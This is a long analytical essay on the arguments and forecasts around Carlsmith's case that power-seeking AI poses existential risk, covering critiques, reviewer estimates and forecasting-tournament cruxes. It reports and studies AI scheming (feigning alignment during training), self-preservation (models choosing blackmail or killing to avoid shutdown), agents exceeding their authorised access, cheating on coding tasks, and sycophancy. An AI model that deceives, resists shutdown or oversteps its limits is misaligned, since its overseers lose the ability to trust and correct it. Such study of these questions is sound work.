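The dispute over the third premise is the most technical. In a separate report, Carlsmith discusses "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. One reason he takes this seriously is a counting argument. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any goal, because behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect training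 to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. Of all the ways to assign an answer to every pair that get the 992 examples right, almost all are wrong about most other sums. Counting the possibilities would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones. Instead, it learned a rule that also worked on sums it had not seen.

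Networks that memorise their training data and fail on new data do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding a network for doing badly on new data, and these lay close to the good networks. Ordinary training still reached a network that was 98.5% accurate on new examples. The usual training method, gradient descent, makes repeated small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, rather than picking a network at random.

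Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The trouble is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

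- 1/3, if one picks two random points on the circle and joins them;
- 1/2, if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles;
- 1/4, if one picks a random point inside the circle and makes it the chord's midpoint.

Like "a random chord" of a circle, "a random mind" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to produce it, which for a mind means specifying how developers will train it.

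Defenders of the argument replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger's preferred version counts the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, and far more of these settings produce a simple pattern of answers than a complicated one. This count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, but it is much less clear that it predicts scheming. One commenter thought it did, because a specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that names a helpful goal, and an open goal could be almost anything. But the same commenter conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story.

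Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Training had produced the wrong goal, as pessimists would expect, but moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training rounds corrected it. The fix was easy because the researchers knew what had gone wrong and could show the agent a case that exposed it. If a wrong goal affects a system's behaviour only once the system can overpower its developers, they may never have such a case to show it.

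Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument doesn't by itself justify such a low figure. They give some other reasons to think scheming unlikely, but only very briefly. For example, small changes in a network's input tend to produce small changes in its output, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. *Counting arguments in AI safety* is also sceptical, but less so. It argues that counting provides some evidence, which deserves less weight the further the counting is from how developers actually train their systems.

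Gyges argues that a counting argument is the core of Yudkowsky and Soares's case too, since they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI system's preferences will match ours however people train it. Barnett and colleagues focus on another argument for that claim, an analogy with evolution. It would have been hard to predict that natural selection would produce people who enjoy ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be just as hard to predict what training will make AI systems want.

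Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection works only on the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly, much as learning does in a brain. They therefore compare training to upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

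This weakens the analogy with evolution, but upbringing is an imperfect analogy as well. Children bring inborn social instincts to their lessons, and developers can't assume that a network has anything similar. Direct control over a network's connections also doesn't help if the developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions a simulated agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

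Nobody knows how wrong a system's goals can be before they become dangerous. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could lead to a future that repeats the same perfect moment forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in this sense too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A system that learns values from many examples may make small errors rather than omit something essential. One of her commenters objected that testing whether a system has learned people's values is much harder than testing whether it has drawn a face correctly.

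Recent misbehaviour by AI systems is the most direct evidence on this premise. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six examples as signs of "alien" drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues reply that these failings are recognisably human and rare. Their being human doesn't help much against Carlsmith's premise, since a system with human failings and superhuman abilities could be misaligned and dangerous. Their rarity is a stronger objection, but how rare failures have to be depends on how much damage a single one can do.

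If the counting argument and the analogy with evolution both fail, the premise is still supported by cases where training has gone wrong. If alignment is easy, the risk of a takeover falls sharply but doesn't disappear, because people might deliberately give an AI system power-seeking goals, as Bales and colleagues point out.

### Power-Seeking

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but thinks only very serious misalignment would lead them to disempower humanity. A system might care far too little about the harm disempowerment would do to people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that harm.

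In Stuart Russell's best-known illustration, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives every living person several tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad doubts that a system so intelligent would understand instructions so badly. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with only this goal, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that its goal was to save lives and end suffering.

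This shows that a language model can recognise the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model will act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's list includes a hypothetical scenario, constructed by Anthropic, in which several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. Both results come from invented situations, and neither establishes how a far more capable system would behave. But the Anthropic scenario does make it harder to rely on a chatbot's polite answers.

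Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof of power-seeking. In the theorem Thorstad examines, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s itself, and V(s) is the most the agent can collect from s onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. Subtracting R(s) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over the different rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers more options than another, it has at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards to states. They also show that keeping its options open is usually best for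 an agent.

A small example shows why this seems alarming. Suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of four states, each with a different reward, and one of those states is being shut down. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18 the agent does better by avoiding it.

Thorstad thinks the theorem supports much less than proponents need. Avoiding shutdown doesn't amount to disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. In the theorem, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in this sense.

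The result also depends on how one describes the situation. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, the example above now has thirteen, and the highest reward is in Dreamland for 10 out of every 13 assignments. If the theorem is a reliable guide to behaviour, then developers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a clever agent might instead see Dreamland as a more elaborate way of being shut down, then the number of states has little to do with what the agent will choose, which undermines the original argument too.

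Thorstad's last objection is similar to Belrose and Pope's. The theorem is about what happens when rewards are swapped, and training doesn't swap rewards at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. An agent with those two values swapped is possible, but he doesn't think it was luck that he turned out differently. Adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more likely to harm her.

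Proponents can give up the theorem and say that a system which badly wants to finish something has a reason to stay switched on. How far it would go depends on what it wants and how badly, and Thorstad says proponents need to provide an argument for that part. Dmitri Gallow has also argued that dangerous power-seeking doesn't follow without more specific assumptions about what AI systems will want. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results assume an AI system draws its desires at random from all possible desires. That assumption is equally unrealistic whether a critic or a proponent makes it.

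In 2026 developers disclosed real cases of AI agents taking actions nobody had authorised. These are better evidence than an interview with GPT-4o, but what they support depends on the agents' motives. An agent that breaks the rules to do better at its assigned task is treating extra access as a means to another aim. This supports the claim that agents will sometimes seek power in practice, the second of Thorstad's three versions of instrumental convergence. It doesn't show that an agent would disempower humanity for the sake of its task. An agent that secretly kept its access after the task was over would be much more worrying.

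If Thorstad is right, the case for this premise depends on other evidence, which now includes those incidents. Even if the premise were false, misaligned systems could still cause serious accidents, and the routes to catastrophe that don't involve power-seeking would remain.

### Disempowerment

A system that seeks power may fail to get it. Grace doubts that individual intelligence is what made humans powerful. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from other people's discoveries and from a society that lets him trade. Within a society, intelligence brings only a moderate advantage. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

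On this view, a system slightly more intelligent than any human won't outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of his time, worked on it. AI systems may also lack wages, property, legal rights and allies. If their owners keep the profits from their work, the systems gain little power by working.

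Grace partly answers this objection herself. AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other, so if those are the sources of human power, AI is well placed to acquire it. Bales and colleagues add that software is easy to copy, so the number of capable systems could grow quickly. They also argue that people may hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI systems control military drones.

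There may also be limits to how far any system can surpass humans. Nobody can do better at noughts and crosses than a careful human player, and Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people do. But to win a struggle for power, a side only has to be better than its opponent.

Grace's most awkward objection for proponents is that the same argument can be made about corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning they should have taken control of the future, but so far people have kept the problems corporations cause within bounds. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. Grace's point is that proponents then have to include these differences in the argument about AI and show that they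 matter. It becomes an argument about systems that no longer need human cooperation, and it applies only once such systems exist.

Even systems able to take power might not do so if people corrected their faults in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity will have only "one try". Engineers have to align an AI system while it is too weak to kill everyone, and if their methods fail once it is strong enough, nobody will survive to learn from the mistake. Barnett and colleagues see no such sharp line. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and people could observe problems and fix them. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it, without finding any general solution to alignment.

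Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the speed of progress makes little difference. They compare AI to unfriendly dragons that people have enslaved, which would roast their captors once grown, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up more slowly would make them safer.

Gradual progress allows many attempts at alignment, but there will still be a first system that could win if it turned against people. The disagreement is about how much engineers can learn about that system from the earlier attempts. Carmakers learn from crashes because future crashes will resemble past ones, but engineers would learn much less from a system that behaved well only because it expected to lose a fight. The 2026 incidents provide some support for each side. Agents overstepped their limits at a stage when people could find out and respond,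 as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but years of patching earlier models had not prevented it.

There will be no takeover if people always correct such systems in time, but if they only nearly always do, a smaller risk remains for as long as they keep building new ones. Grace's doubts about intelligence are mostly reasons to expect the danger later. She allows that AI systems might gain control in the long run, as they come to do most of the world's thinking, though by then people might have had decades of practice at stopping them.

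### Catastrophe

Carlsmith gives his last premise a 95% probability, and most critics don't dispute it. Thorstad lists several ways to deny it, without endorsing any of them. Some philosophers think that creating happy people does not make the world better, so the absence of future generations would be no loss. Others fear that our descendants would suffer. Still others think that whatever replaces humans might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Adam Bales has separately distinguished three things "disempowerment" could mean, and Thorstad reports that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

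The view about future generations does not justify killing people already alive, so it is a weak defence of any takeover that involves mass killing. It is a stronger defence of a peaceful loss of control followed by a slow decline in the human population.

Grace argues that people disagree about values even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range, and a slightly misaligned AI system's values might fall within that range. For most people, the long-term future would then be no worse than if other humans had decided it. This is a good objection to the idea that any misalignment is fatal, but it is less convincing at this point in Carlsmith's argument, where the systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and taken power from practically everyone against their designers' wishes. Systems that do this probably don't have values in the normal human range, though many human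 conquerors have behaved similarly.

Whether rule by AI would be bad is largely a question of values, so no experiment could settle it. A successful objection to this premise would change our assessment of how bad the predicted events would be, but not how likely they are. Someone who wanted to keep living under human government would have as much reason as before to prevent them.

### When a word changes its meaning

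Some objections don't target any one premise. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They object that "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

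Logicians call this mistake equivocation. For example, a feather is light, and nothing light is dark, so a feather can't be dark. Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true, so the conclusion doesn't follow. In the argument about AI, the word with two senses is "intelligence". It can mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end, or general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's ends and change them. The table shows how Müller and Cannon see the two premises.

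| Meaning of "intelligence" | Superintelligent AI would be out of human control | Any level of intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | not established | may well be true |
| General | plausible | false |

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* argues that the second premise is false in the bottom row because a system able to reflect on its goals would look for rational and ethical coherence, and so might not keep its original goal. At least one premise is therefore doubtful if a proponent uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If the premises use the two different senses, the paper concludes that the argument is invalid.

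Cannon then published a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, inviting readers to find mistakes in the paper. Bales and colleagues give two replies, the first of which concerns the bottom row. Some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without undergoing the transforming self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. If general intelligence often goes with dangerous goals in humans, it could do so in AI systems too.

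In the second reply, which concerns the top row, Bales and colleagues argue that proponents don't need a unified notion of intelligence, only systems that are highly capable at tasks useful for gaining power. A system could be extremely good at hacking, persuasion and designing weapons without questioning its goals. Carlsmith's premises avoid the charge because he defines the systems by what they can do. Müller and Cannon could still say that nothing will be good enough at all these tasks unless it can also reflect on its goals. They would then need to explain why reflection leads to goals that are safe for humans, since a system could examine its goals carefully and decide to keep them.

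The orthogonality thesis can cause a similar problem, because it concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the case for worrying about AI tends to treat hostile systems as probable. Two premises about what might happen support only the conclusion that such systems are possible.

Grace finds a similar problem in the word "goal-directed". Economic pressure favours goal-directed systems in the sense that people want machines that can achieve a given objective. The claim that almost any goal would be disastrous applies to a utility maximiser, which has reason to control everything that could affect its goal. A system can reliably work towards making Walmart profitable without pursuing every possible way to do so. Both premises might therefore be true in their own senses without the dangerous kind of system ever existing.

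Other words in the argument can shift in the same way.

| Word | Sense in which a premise is easy to support | Sense needed for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | works towards an objective someone gives it | consistently takes any opportunity to further its goal |
| Misaligned | has goals that differ at all from the intended ones | would accept humanity's disempowerment |
| Power | being well placed to achieve one's goals | control over humanity |

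These shifts can distort a probability estimate even without an obvious logical mistake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people will build goal-directed systems in the weak sense, but only a 30% chance that they will build maximisers. If they do build maximisers, there is a 65% chance that some will seek power. A forecaster who multiplies 80% by 65% gets 52%, but the 65% applies only to maximisers. Using the strong sense throughout gives 30% times 65%, or 19.5%. A complete estimate would also include the risk that weakly goal-directed systems seek power, but that risk needs its own probability.

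Proponents can repair an argument of this kind by choosing one meaning and keeping to it. Grace notes that systems can be goal-directed to any degree between a thermostat and a maximiser, so proponents have to specify how much goal-directedness is enough for disaster and how strongly the market and training push systems towards it. She regards both as empirical questions that the basic case leaves open. In 2022 she concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern because enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly, though she didn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

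## How reviewers and forecasters identify the decisive premises

The least likely of Carlsmith's premises is not always the one the conclusion depends on most, and neither has to be a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a particular person's view of the conclusion. A critic with limited time would probably start with the premise that looks least likely, and that may be the wrong choice.

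Suppose a farmer's field will flood tonight if it rains heavily and either the sluice gate jams or the pump fails. She gives these three events the probabilities in the table and treats them as independent, so she puts the risk of a flood at 54%.

| Event | Probability | Load | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average change on finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 90% | 54 points | 60% | 0% | 11 points |
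| The gate jams | 20% | 9 points | 90% | 45% | 14 points |
| The pump fails | 50% | 36 points | 90% | 18% | 36 points |

The jammed gate is the least probable event, but ruling it out would lower her risk by only 9 points, because the pump may fail anyway. The risk depends most on heavy rain, since the field can't flood without it. But she already expects rain, so confirming it would raise her estimate only from 54% to 60%. Her crux is the pump, because testing it would change her estimate by 36 points whether it worked or failed.

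Her brother has already tested the pump and knows it works. He puts the risk at 18%, and his crux is the gate, because the risk is 90% if it jams and zero if it doesn't. They agree completely about how floods happen, but they need different information.

### How far each premise could move

In a product of probabilities like Carlsmith's, halving any one of them halves the total. But the lower a probability is, the more room it has to rise. Carlsmith puts Catastrophe at 95%, so raising it to 100% would increase his total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. He puts Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment at 40% each, so raising either to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5, to about 13%.

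The probability of any premise could in principle fall to zero. How far it is likely to fall depends on the evidence, and one rough guide is how much informed people already disagree about the premise.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review a draft of the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists twelve published reviews, some of which he added later. Four are by philosophers: Thorstad, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. The other eight are by Soares, Lifland, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team and an anonymous academic computer scientist.

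The reviewers' estimates of the total risk by 2070 range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The median is just under 3%, and seven of the twelve are below Carlsmith's 5%. The estimates show where people who had read the same argument disagreed, but they are not a poll of experts, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. The table compares one of the highest estimates with three of the lowest.

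| Premise | Kokotajlo | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 77% | 65% | 25% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 75% | 40% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Power-Seeking | 90% | 65% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| Stated total | 65% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

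Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. Reviewers could give a total that differed from the product, and he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

Kokotajlo gives every premise a higher probability than Aschenbrenner does, and his overall probability, the product of these figures, is 84 times as high. They disagree most about Disempowerment, but adopting Kokotajlo's 95% there would raise Aschenbrenner's overall probability only from 0.5% to 2.5%. Garfinkel's overall probability is almost the same as Aschenbrenner's, but he disagrees with Kokotajlo most about Alignment Difficulty. An argument that persuaded one of these two sceptics might have much less effect on the other.

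Thorstad is nearly as confident as Kokotajlo about Possibility and just as confident about Catastrophe. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from Alignment Difficulty, where they differ by a factor of 750, and Disempowerment, where they differ by a factor of 190. Alignment Difficulty is the premise Thorstad finds least probable, but it is hardly a crux for him. If someone proved it to him, his estimate of the total risk would rise a thousandfold and still be only 0.02%, because of his other doubts.

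Logarithms turn each reviewer's product into a sum to which every premise contributes a share, so more of the reviewers can be compared at once. Eight reviewers have a figure for every premise in Carlsmith's summary, leaving out Thorstad, whose very low figures would swamp the rest. Among these eight, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation in the totals, Possibility for a fifth, Power-Seeking for a sixth, Catastrophe for a tenth and Incentives for almost none. No single premise explains the spread, though eight people are too few for the exact shares to mean much.

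Some of the disagreement about particular premises is also smaller than it looks. The anonymous engineer gives Power-Seeking 10% and Disempowerment 90%, while Aschenbrenner gives them 65% and 20%, but the engineer's two figures multiply to 9% and Aschenbrenner's to 13%. Both expect people to notice and correct problems. The engineer expects this to happen before AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, and Aschenbrenner expects it to happen mostly afterwards. Anyone who looked only at the Disempowerment figures would mistake the engineer for one of the most worried reviewers.

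Reviewers may also have interpreted the same premise differently. The anonymous computer scientist was almost certain that the systems would be possible, but gave Catastrophe a probability far below 0.1%, while every other reviewer who answered gave it at least 50%. Carlsmith notes in his summary that this reviewer may have misinterpreted the premise.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith

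Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that are settled within a year or two. The company Good Judgment asked 21 of them to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each of his premises. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team on a platform where other superforecasters joined in, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the medians of those forecasts. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the exercise.

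| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, all premises so far | Superforecasters, all premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their figures for the first four together imply a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 14%. They differ mainly on whether such a disaster would grow until humanity had lost power for good, which he gives a 40% chance and they give 5%. A proponent would do little to change their minds by defending Alignment Difficulty, which they already rated more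 probable than he did.

The superforecasters' median estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. The two figures can differ even when each person's estimates are consistent. Suppose three people give one premise 100%, 10% and 10%, and a second premise 10%, 100% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying these medians gives 1%. But the three people's estimates for both premises together are 10%, 10% and 1%, with a median of 10%. Some superforecasters may also have committed the multiple-stage fallacy, which Good Judgment asked them about in its survey.

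On separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith notes that the 40% is compatible with their 80% for Possibility because the two questions define the technology differently, but he wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify a gap that large.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat, accepting that lower numbers had to reduce his confidence if higher ones would have raised it. He didn't lower it further because the written reviews hadn't moved him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He saw even less reason to defer to the superforecasters on Catastrophe, because he thinks it is largely an ethical question. That is fair,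 but it explains little of the gap, since replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would still make the product of their medians only 0.5%.

### An attempt to find shared cruxes

Comparing probabilities shows where people disagree, but not what evidence would reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, looked for such evidence through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and then try to agree in advance on what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024).

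The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. It brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, including AI safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Open Philanthropy funded this project too. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views.

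Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the study defined narrowly as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately.

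The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them about whether an event would happen by 2030. Everyone then made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent longer on another four questions. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. One score, the "value of information", measures how much a person expects her estimate to move when she learns the answer. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. This question is a relatively good crux by the standards of the study, although the answer provides only about 2% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

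The "value of discrimination" measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they both know the answer to a question. The question that scored highest was whether an organisation that tests AI systems, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world. The study illustrates the calculation with a sceptic, "Blake", and a concerned participant, "Yael".

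| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 points. It would widen to about 30 points if the answer is yes and narrow to about 19 if it is no. A yes would widen it because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes by their probabilities, measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and calculate that the answer should close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points. They expect most of the narrowing to come from concerned people becoming less worried if the tests keep finding nothing.

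A low estimate also limits how much a sceptic can expect her estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise it to 1%, since a higher chance would by itself put the risk above 0.1%. The median sceptic would raise the risk to 1% if the METR question came out yes, but gave that outcome only a 1% chance. So a sceptic may have no strong crux in this sense and still be ready to change her mind a great deal if something surprising happens.

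The two groups also differed on which evidence would change their minds. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, followed by whether forecasters would expect a technology capable of killing everyone. The most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would cut her estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change hers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such changes of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. Each group expected that evidence to persuade them only if it had already persuaded people who reason as they do.

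Some popular topics mattered very little. The median member of each group would not change her estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030. Most participants would change their estimates if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, but not in the same direction. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that powerful AI can be controlled, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

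*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects in various fields. The projects usually produced a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner, though the sample included only people who had completed a project. The AI collaboration did reasonably well by that standard, even though almost nobody switched sides.

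### Disagreeing a little about everything

Two people can disagree widely about the risk because they disagree about a single question. In another of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They differ because she gives such growth a 1% chance and he gives it 44%. Once they know in 2030 whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely.

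Neither the real participants nor most of Carlsmith's reviewers were like this. Suppose one person gives each of six premises 90% and another gives each 60%. Neither would find the other's estimate for any one premise outlandish, but their probabilities that all six are true are 53% and 4.7%. If new evidence proves one of the premises, those probabilities rise to 59% and 7.8%. Even after losing the argument over that premise, the second person is much less worried than the first was at the start.

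Someone who gives every premise a lower probability probably has a general reason for doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and often started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, observed that the sceptics tended to think catastrophe requires a chain of conditions to hold, as Carlsmith does, while the concerned thought survival requires one, as Soares does. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

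These background expectations affect every stage at once, like the candidate's hidden strength in Silver's forecast. A debate that goes through the premises in turn may never mention them. But they are open to argument. The sceptics could check how often slow change was the right forecast for earlier technologies, and the concerned group could check how often predictions based on long theoretical arguments have been correct. Until someone does this carefully, a critic of one premise shouldn't expect to persuade people whose doubts or fears come from these expectations.

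The groups were also closer on some questions than in their headline forecasts. They gave almost the same chance of AI outperforming humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, and the sceptics after. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

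The choice of outcome also matters. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the institute's summary of the project, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that his probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but that he thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI. He found the focus on extinction possibly misleading. But the groups still disagreed when the outcome was broader than extinction. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the other group's was 1%.

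### Forecasts that have come due

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) have since published the collaboration's work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Most of its questions run until 2030, so the best available test of the two kinds of forecaster comes from an earlier tournament. In 2022 the institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

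By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups greatly underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one question. The superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

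The experts' smaller error on that question is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' slower timelines. It is much weaker evidence about Disempowerment, where the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith, because success on olympiad problems is little guide to how governments would respond to a disaster. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute hopes that the 2030 results will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risks.

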